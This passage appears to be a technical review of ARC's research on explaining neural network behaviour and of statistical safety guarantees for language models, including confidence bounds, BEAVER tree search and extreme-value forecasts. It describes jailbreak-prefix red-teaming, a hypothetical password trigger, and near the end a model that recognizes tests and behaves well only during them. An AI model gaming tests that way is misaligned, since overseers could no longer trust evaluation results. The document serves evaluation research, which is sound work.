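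Advice is useful only if it can be found, so the "train and explain" version of the principle includes an algorithm for finding it. This explaining algorithm receives the same random seed as the training algorithm and may run for at most a constant multiple of the training time. The estimator must match sampling on average over both seeds and contexts. If explaining takes as long as training, the total computation doubles, which ARC considers a small increase.

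### A trained output layer

ARC's first serious attempt at trained weights concerns networks with one very wide hidden layer. The hidden weights are random and stay fixed, gradient descent trains the output weights, and the network applies a non-linear function at the end. ARC does not expect cumulant propagation to work here, because for some output weights the largest cumulants are not the low-order ones.

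The proposed alternative approximates the last pre-activation by a high-degree polynomial in the n₀ inputs. Its Hermite coefficients of degree d form a d-dimensional array with n₀ entries along each side. Every cumulant of the pre-activation is then a sum over all the ways to link copies of these arrays into a connected network, where each link is a sum over a shared index. If the polynomial is purely quadratic, the only array is a matrix A and the only networks are rings, which give the tr(Aᵏ) formula from the one-layer case. With arrays of higher degree, there are infinitely many networks.

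The estimator receives the arrays as advice. ARC finds that they fit if the hidden width exceeds 1/ε², the number of samples the estimator must match. It also believes that an algorithm could learn the arrays alongside gradient descent. Advice for the output weights can be only about as long as the hidden layer is wide, which is a demanding limit because, with 100 inputs, the degree-3 array alone has 171,700 distinct entries.

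Summing the infinite series is still an open problem. Brute force works if the hidden layer is vastly wider than the input, but ARC reported only partial progress for less extreme widths. The cumulants must also determine the mean of the final output accurately, and the cubic example shows that a few cumulants may not be enough.

### AlgZoo

In announcing its estimation contest, the Alignment Research Center acknowledged that trained networks are difficult even when they are tiny. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of such networks, with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. The best-studied family reads a list of numbers and outputs the position of the second-largest. These are recurrent networks, which update d hidden neurons h after each number x:

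h ← ReLU(Ah + bx).

After the last number, a third matrix turns h into one score per position, and the network's answer is the position with the highest score. The goal is to estimate from the weights how accurate the network is on standard Gaussian inputs.

| Hidden neurons | List length | Parameters | Accuracy | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | all but about 1 in 13,000 | fully understood |
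| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% | more or less understood |
| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% | not understood |

A hand-built network with perfect accuracy uses two neurons to find the second-largest number in a list of two, which is the smaller one. The neurons' final values are max(x₂ − x₁, 0) and max(x₁ − x₂, 0), and whichever is positive identifies the smaller number.

The trained version occasionally gives the wrong answer. The difference between its two scores is linear in each of six wedges of the plane, where it equals a₁x₁ − a₂x₂ with positive coefficients. In four wedges, knowing which coefficient is larger is enough to show that the answers are correct. In the other two, the coefficients agree to about one part in 2¹¹, so the boundary between the two answers is tilted about 2⁻¹² radians from the line x₁ = x₂. The tilt occurs on both sides of the origin, so the fraction of wrong answers is about 2⁻¹¹/(2π),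 or 1 in 13,000. Calculating this fraction takes a handful of operations, whereas estimating it by sampling would take tens of thousands of runs.

ARC also measures, in bits, how surprising each step of an explanation is. A yes-or-no check that could have gone either way counts as one bit. Checking the signs of the ten weights and the sizes of four of them adds 14 bits, comparing coefficients in four wedges adds 4, and finding near-equality in the other two adds 22, for a total of 40. ARC's criterion for full understanding is that the total be no more than the amount of selection that training applied, and 40 bits plausibly meets it.

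Going through every linear piece does not scale, because the number of pieces grows exponentially with the length of the list. For the 32-parameter network, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks and roughly matched the efficiency of sampling.

ARC identified the role of five neurons in the 432-parameter network. Two of them track the running maximum. If their values are p and q, the next number x changes p to p + q and q to max(x − p − q, 0). For the list 1, 5, 3, 8, the pair goes through (0, 1), (1, 4), (5, 0) and (5, 3). The sum p + q is always the largest number so far, and p is the largest before the latest number. The other three neurons use these values to compute differences between maxima and the latest number, and two of them leave one earlier number out of the maximum.

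Such "leave-one-out" maxima are useful because leaving out a number changes the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest number. ARC built a network by hand with 22 hidden neurons that computes all ten leave-one-out maxima and reaches 99% accuracy. But most of the trained network's other 11 neurons have dense connections that do not match this design, and the roles of the first five are only approximate. ARC could not use this partial understanding to estimate the trained network's accuracy well. Testing the network on a thousand random lists gives its accuracy to within about 0.7 percentage points.

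ARC would consider matching sampling on this network a major breakthrough. To rule out lucky guesses, ARC proposes testing a method on many copies of the network with noise added to the weights. In a 2026 comment on ARC's plans, an outside developer claimed to have computed the accuracy exactly, as 0.953019, but kept the code private. The claimed value matches a sampled value to all six decimal places. Even a million samples would leave an uncertainty of about 0.0002, so the two numbers probably came from the same samples.

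### Coincidences and explanations

ARC's program rests on the belief that a sufficiently surprising pattern has a reason. Mathematicians sometimes call this the no-coincidence principle, following Timothy Gowers. The computational no-coincidence conjecture makes part of this principle precise. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) restates the conjecture for random reversible circuits, which map 3n bits to 3n bits without losing information.

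The rare property is that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. There are 2²ⁿ such inputs, and each has a chance of about 2⁻ⁿ of giving such an output, so a typical circuit has about 2ⁿ exceptions. If the outputs were independent, the chance of having none would be about e^(−2ⁿ), or 10⁻⁴⁴⁵ for n = 10. The conjecture is that some polynomial-time verifier accepts a suitable explanation for every circuit with the property, and rejects every explanation for 99% of random circuits. The verifier does not have to prove the property, so it may accept some circuits that lack the property, as long as these are rare. If the conjecture is false, circuits can behave in extremely unusual ways without any checkable sign of it, and trained networks might do so too.

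Dunbar and Aaronson looked for neural networks that could replace the circuits. This requires a random network's outputs at different inputs to be nearly independent, and those of deep ReLU networks are not. In an infinitely wide network with a suitable weight variance and no biases, if the pre-activations at two inputs are uncorrelated in one layer, their correlation in the next is m²/E[g²], where m is the mean of the non-linear function g under a standard Gaussian. So they stay uncorrelated only if m is zero. Dunbar and Aaronson show that for non-linear g with mean zero, the correlation falls exponentially with depth, unless the two inputs are multiples of each other. Tanh has mean zero, and so does ReLU after subtracting 0.399. For the shifted ReLU, each layer multiplies small correlations by about 0.73.

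The result for finite networks relies on the expansion in *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* and doesn't bound the terms that the expansion omits. At polynomial width, it leaves a dependence between outputs that is only polynomially small, compared with exponentially small for random circuits.

Dunbar and Aaronson then state a version of the conjecture for tanh networks with n inputs and n outputs, but take no position on whether it is true. The property is that none of the 2ⁿ inputs with entries ±1 makes all outputs negative. As stated, this property does not seem rare. Each input makes all n outputs negative with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so the expected number of such inputs is one. If the outputs for different inputs were independent, about 37% of networks would have no such input, and no verifier could accept all of these while rejecting 99% of networks. Considering only the first n/2 outputs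 would avoid this problem, because the expected number of inputs that make them all negative would then be 2^(n/2).

### Objections and replies

Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient observer learns more from its code than from its input-output behaviour. If someone scrambled a neural network this way, its finished weights would reveal nothing useful. To get around this, ARC proposes watching the training process and recording structure as it forms. This may work for developers who train their own models, but not for weights of unknown origin.

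The compression idea has a related difficulty. A network might first apply a one-way function, which is easy to compute but infeasible to invert, to some of its own weights. If the rest of the computation depends on the result, a short description of the weights may not help. The advice would need to describe the structure of the result instead.

Real inputs cause another problem, because we know the distribution of users' questions only from examples. ARC accepts learning about the inputs from samples, because training may have shaped the model to look good to its evaluators, but nothing has shaped the world that way. Suppose the inputs are Gaussian with known variance 1 and an unknown mean, which happens to be 0, and we want the probability that an input exceeds 3. Estimating the mean from the samples and then computing the probability gives a squared error about 69 times smaller than counting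 how many samples exceed 3. This gain depends on the inputs being Gaussian. If they are not, the estimate of the tail will have an error that more data cannot remove. ARC has spent little time on this problem so far.

Even a proof of the matching sampling principle would not provide an error bar for a particular network, because the error is averaged over contexts and, in the "train and explain" version, over training seeds too. The estimator also uses its advice without verifying it. ARC defends this choice with the example of a training process that tries many random networks and keeps one with an unusual mean. The explaining algorithm can include how the network was chosen in the advice, but it cannot include a short proof. Making the advice verifiable would require multiplying the estimator's allowed time by the number of parameters, which is infeasible for a model with billions of them.

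The most basic doubt is whether training can produce the advice at all. According to the overview, ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial case of finding structure and using it, and continued failure on toy examples would be a "huge red flag". In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) thinks it very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, but gives less than even odds that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon. The "train and explain" version requires this second claim. He puts the chance of achieving ARC's most ambitious goals in time at about 10%, and thinks that if the approach fails, there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

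## Guarantees for large language models from samples and from token probabilities

Two kinds of guarantee are available today for models with billions of parameters. One comes from running the model on random inputs and applying a confidence bound. The other applies to a single prompt and comes from adding up the exact probabilities of the model's possible replies.

### Means need a known range

If a quantity always lies between a and b, Hoeffding's inequality limits the error of an average over N independent samples:

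P( |sample average − true mean| ≥ t ) ≤ 2 exp( −2Nt²/(b − a)² ).

It holds for every N and every distribution on that range. For 95% confidence, it requires about 1.84 (b − a)²/t² samples.

No such result is possible without a known range or some other limit on the tails. Raghu Raj Bahadur and Leonard Savage proved in 1956 that no procedure gives a useful confidence interval for the mean of every distribution that has a mean. If we move a probability of 1/(100N) from any distribution to a single distant value, N samples miss that value about 99% of the time, so the data nearly always look the same as before. But we can shift the mean by any amount by choosing a distant enough value, so an interval that is valid in all these cases would have to be infinitely long. Knowing an upper bound on the variance helps, but knowing only that the variance is finite does not.

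Normalization layers bound some of a language model's activations. With learned gains of 1, RMSNorm scales a 4,096-channel vector to a squared length of 4,096, so each channel lies between −64 and 64. The table shows how many samples it takes, given this range, to estimate one channel's mean to within 0.01 at 95% confidence.

| Method | What it uses | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | the range | 302 million |
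| Empirical Bernstein | the range and a sample variance of 1 | 290,000 |
| Chebyshev | a proof that the variance is at most 1 | 200,000 |
| Normal approximation | a standard deviation of 1 | 38,000, without a finite-sample guarantee |

Hoeffding's inequality needs so many samples because it must hold even for a channel that jumps between −64 and 64. The normal approximation can give too narrow an interval when large values are rare, as they can be with massive activations. For example, if a channel equals 64 on one input in 4,096 and 0 on all others, its mean is about 0.016. There is a 78% chance that 1,000 samples are all zero, and the normal approximation then gives an interval of zero width around 0.

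Empirical Bernstein bounds use the variance V of the samples themselves. In the form that Andreas Maurer and Massimiliano Pontil proved in 2009, the error is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no larger than

√( 2V ln(4/δ)/N ) + 7(b − a) ln(4/δ)/(3(N − 1)).

The first term shrinks at the same rate as the normal approximation. The second allows for rare large values that the samples may have missed.

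To use Chebyshev's inequality, we need a proven bound on the variance, and normalization bounds only the average variance over the channels. The squares of the 4,096 channel values add up to 4,096, so the average variance is at most 1. With 200,000 samples, we can therefore be 95% confident that the root-mean-square error of the estimated means over all channels is below 0.01, although the error in a particular channel may be larger.

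In each case the samples must be independent. Tokens from the same text are dependent, so each sample should come from a separate text. Higher moments also take many more samples to estimate. The square of a channel lies between 0 and 4,096, so estimating its mean to within 0.01 takes about 300 billion samples by Hoeffding's inequality.

The residual stream is not normalized, but its range is finite because each block receives a normalized input and its weights limit how much it can add. A range derived this way may be far wider than the values that occur. Even if someone proved that no activation in Gemma 3 27B exceeds 696,320, the largest value that Chen and colleagues measured, Hoeffding's inequality would require about 3.6 trillion samples to estimate a mean to within 1.

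### Failure rates

For a failure rate, each trial gives 0 or 1 and the number of failures follows a binomial distribution. Clopper–Pearson bounds, which date from 1934, use this distribution directly. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the failure rate at which a result with as few failures as the observed one has a probability of 5%. With no failures in N trials, it solves

(1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N,

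because the logarithm of 20 is about 3. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, use the two-sided version, which leaves 2.5% on each side and gives about 3.7/N.

After 10,000 trials without a failure, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 0.03%, compared with 1.2% from Hoeffding's inequality. With four failures, the first limit is about 0.09%. The number of trials has to be fixed in advance, because testing until the limit looks good enough invalidates the 95% confidence. Checking 1,000 properties at once on the same N trials raises the limit for each only from about 3/N to about 10/N if there are no failures.

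### Certificates for a distribution of prompts

Several groups have applied these bounds to language models. In *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2024) bound the probability that a model treats demographic groups alike. Each trial uses a set of prompts that share a random prefix and differ only in the group they mention. A bias detector compares the replies, and a Clopper–Pearson confidence interval bounds the probability that the detector finds no bias.

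The prefixes are random tokens, mixtures of known jailbreaks (texts that get a model to ignore its safety training), or jailbreaks with slight changes to the vectors that represent their tokens. Changing these vectors requires open weights, but the other two types also work for closed models. Prefixes based on jailbreaks easily brought out biased replies, and larger models were not consistently fairer.

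Writing down a distribution of realistic prompts is difficult. Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) propose a programming language for this in *Lumos*. A program describes situations as a graph, draws random parts of the graph and turns them into prompts. For example, a program that tests long conversations can use harmful questions as nodes, with edges between questions of similar meaning. A random path through the graph then gives a conversation that moves naturally from one question to the next.

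With this language, they tested Qwen-VL, a model that takes images as well as text, on driving scenes. For right turns in the rain, they found with high confidence that the probability of a safe answer was at most 10%. Establishing such a limit at 95% confidence requires at least 29 independent scenes, even if the model fails in every one. They also found, with 95% confidence, that Qwen3-4B has at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information when given a prompt drawn from a distribution of adversarial prompts.

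### Adding up the probabilities of replies

Anyone who has a model's weights can compute the probability of a particular reply to a prompt. One run of the network, called a forward pass, gives the exact probability of every possible next token. The probability of the whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. The possible replies form a tree that is far too large to search in full, but a few branches often contain much of the probability.

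Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, use this to bound the probability that a reply passes a given check. The algorithm starts with an empty reply and repeats three steps:

1. Select the most probable unresolved reply in the tree, whether complete or partial.
2. If it is complete, run the check and record its probability as passed or failed.
3. If it is partial, run the model once and add every possible next token as a new branch.

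The total probability of the passed replies is a lower bound on the probability that a reply passes, and 1 minus the total for the failed replies is an upper bound. Both bounds hold at every step. The algorithm stops when no unresolved reply has a probability above a chosen tolerance ε, or when it uses up its budget of forward passes.

In a small example from the paper, a model suggests a command for listing files, and commands that delete files or change permissions fail a check. After eight forward passes with a tolerance of 0.08, replies with a total probability of 0.58 have passed the check and one with a probability of 0.09 has failed. The probability of an acceptable reply is therefore between 0.58 and 0.91. If a single forbidden word makes a reply fail, the algorithm can discard a branch as soon as that word appears. In the example, this saves three forward passes and lowers the upper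 bound to 0.83.

Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no other method of this kind reaches the tolerance ε in fewer passes. Every such method must extend each partial reply whose probability exceeds ε, and theirs extends only those. The gap between the bounds can still be large, because thousands of replies with probabilities below ε can together account for a large share of the probability.

The experiments covered five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. Each task used 300 prompts, each a random combination of a request and an adversarial system prompt. One task checked replies of up to 16 tokens for real email addresses from the Enron corpus, and another used a classifier to check replies of up to 32 tokens for toxic language. The table gives the average bounds on the probability that a reply passes the check. Its last column applies a Clopper–Pearson bound to the 300 prompts, counting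 a prompt as risky if its probability of passing is provably below 90%.

| Model | No leaked address | No toxic language | Share of prompts risky for toxicity, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 51.3% to 51.7% | 68.4% to 90.8% | at least 13.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 52.7% to 53.6% | 3.1% to 31.7% | at least 90.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 47.0% to 51.3% | 0.4% to 39.4% | at least 83.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 46.6% to 48.6% | 56.6% to 78.6% | at least 25.8% |
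| Llama 3.3 70B | 51.0% to 52.3% | 2.2% to 23.7% | at least 89.5% |

For email addresses, 15 to 26 passes per prompt narrowed the gap to at most 4.3 percentage points. For toxicity, the gap was still 21 to 39 points after roughly 450 to 600 passes, because there are many more ways to finish a sentence than to write an address. Model size made little difference. A toxicity prompt took about two minutes on one graphics processor for most models and two for Llama.

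Closing the larger gaps takes a lot of computation. With Qwen3-4B on toxicity, lowering the tolerance from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁴ took seven times as many passes and reduced the gap only from 22 to 18 points. If this rate continued, reducing the gap to one point would take hundreds of trillions of passes. The unresolved replies therefore make it hard to prove that failures are rare, as undecided cells do for networks with continuous inputs.

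The gap depends strongly on how the model picks its tokens. The table's results come from sampling tokens with exactly the model's probabilities, but many deployed systems favour likely tokens and never use unlikely ones. With one such setting, Qwen3-4B's gap fell to 3.6 points for toxicity, and from 25 points to 1.1 for a third task, on insecure code.

Wadhwa and colleagues compare their tree search with a method that samples replies and adds up the exact probability of each distinct reply. On toxicity, the tree search certified 7.6 times as many risky prompts with less than a quarter of the forward passes. But the sampling method is a weak baseline if 95% confidence is enough, because 29 independent replies without a violation show at that confidence that the failure rate is below 10%, however varied the replies are. At 32 tokens each, this takes at most 928 passes. The tree search used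 about 560 passes per prompt for Qwen3-4B and left 104 of the 300 prompts undecided.

The tree bounds also have numerical uncertainty, because the token probabilities that a server returns vary slightly between runs. Two identical runs classified three to six of the 300 prompts differently. The proof is exact for the probabilities it is given, but doesn't cover errors in computing them.

Long replies are harder to search because the tree grows with every token. Reasoning models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, so Wadhwa and colleagues sample the chain and search only the answers that follow it. With one reasoning model, the draft code passed the check in 164 chains, but the final code was provably risky after 80 of them. In the cases they inspected, the plan had not changed, but the draft stopped before the dangerous line, so reading the reasoning did not reveal the risk.

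### Proving that a rare reply is possible

One branch of the tree is enough to prove that a failure is possible. Nazeri and colleagues use the model's activations to search for harmful replies. They subtract the average activation for harmless example replies from the average for harmful ones, and favour branches whose activations point in the resulting direction. A poor direction makes the search less effective, but the result is still a valid lower bound because it consists of exact probabilities.

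This search can show that a model is unsafe, but not that it is safe. For one prompt to Llama 3.2 3B, it proved that the probability of a harmful reply is at least 4.3 × 10⁻⁷, using about 1,000 generated tokens. Ordinary sampling with the same number of tokens found no harmful reply, which gave an upper limit of 5.2% at 95% confidence. Together, the two results leave a range of about five orders of magnitude for the true probability.

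### Forecasts from the most dangerous prompts

Jones and colleagues try to predict failures in deployments much larger than the test. For each test prompt, they measure its elicitation probability, the chance that a reply shows the unwanted behaviour. They then extrapolate from the ten highest values. Extreme-value theory describes how the largest of many random values typically grow with their number, and suggests here that

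−ln Qₙ ≈ C n^(−k),

where Qₙ is the elicitation probability that one prompt in n exceeds, and C and k are fitted constants.

For example, suppose one prompt in 100 has a failure probability above 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has one above 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks by a third for every tenfold increase in n, so the formula predicts that one prompt in 10,000 has a failure probability above about 0.2%, and one in 100,000 above about 1.7%. A test of 1,000 prompts with one reply each would most likely have shown no failures.

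The forecasts used 100 to 1,000 test prompts to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. In the tests on dangerous chemical and biological information, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, and 34% were too low. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so the remaining 28% must have been off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average.

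These forecasts are not provable guarantees, because the theory applies in the limit of ever more extreme values and under conditions that nobody has verified for language models. For example, a password that appears in one prompt in a million and always unlocks harmful replies would not affect the ten highest values in a small test.

Even exact elicitation probabilities for the tested prompts would not improve the guarantee for a whole distribution of prompts by much. If a fraction 3/N of prompts always lead to failure, a random sample of N prompts contains none of them about 5% of the time. Without information about untested prompts, a test of N prompts that shows no sign of failure therefore cannot rule out a failure rate of about 3/N at 95% confidence, however precisely one analyses each prompt.

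### When the prompts or the checks are wrong

All guarantees for a distribution of prompts assume that the test prompts are independent draws from the distribution of real prompts. If the two distributions differ, the failure rate can rise by as much as the total variation distance between them. For example, 3,000 tests without a failure give an upper limit of 0.1% on the failure rate, but if 1% of real prompts are of a kind that the tests never included, the true rate could be about 1.1%.

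If no prompt is more than k times as common in use as in the tests, the failure rate can rise at most k-fold. Attackers can break this condition by repeatedly sending a prompt that causes a failure. Jones and colleagues suggest building test sets from past usage or a small beta test, but acknowledge that attackers adapt and that people find new uses for a model.

The guarantees also depend on the classifier used to check replies. In earlier toxicity tests by Wadhwa and colleagues, raising the classifier's threshold from 0.4 to 0.8 reduced the number of risky prompts for Llama 3.1 8B from 243 to 201 out of 318. All of these bounds count harmful replies that the classifier misses as safe.

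A model that recognizes tests and behaves well only during them can pass any number of tests. The confidence bound remains correct for the test prompts. But if the model can always distinguish test prompts from real ones, the total variation distance between their distributions is 1, and the bound places no limit on the failure rate in real use. Drawing test prompts at random from real traffic helps only if nothing else in the model's input reveals that it is being tested.

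A bound for a single prompt holds whether or not the model classifies the prompt as a test. The token probabilities depend only on the weights and the full input, which includes the system prompt, the earlier conversation, and any documents or tool results. They are therefore the same in a test and in real use if every input token is the same. An AI agent that works for hours may never receive exactly the same input twice.
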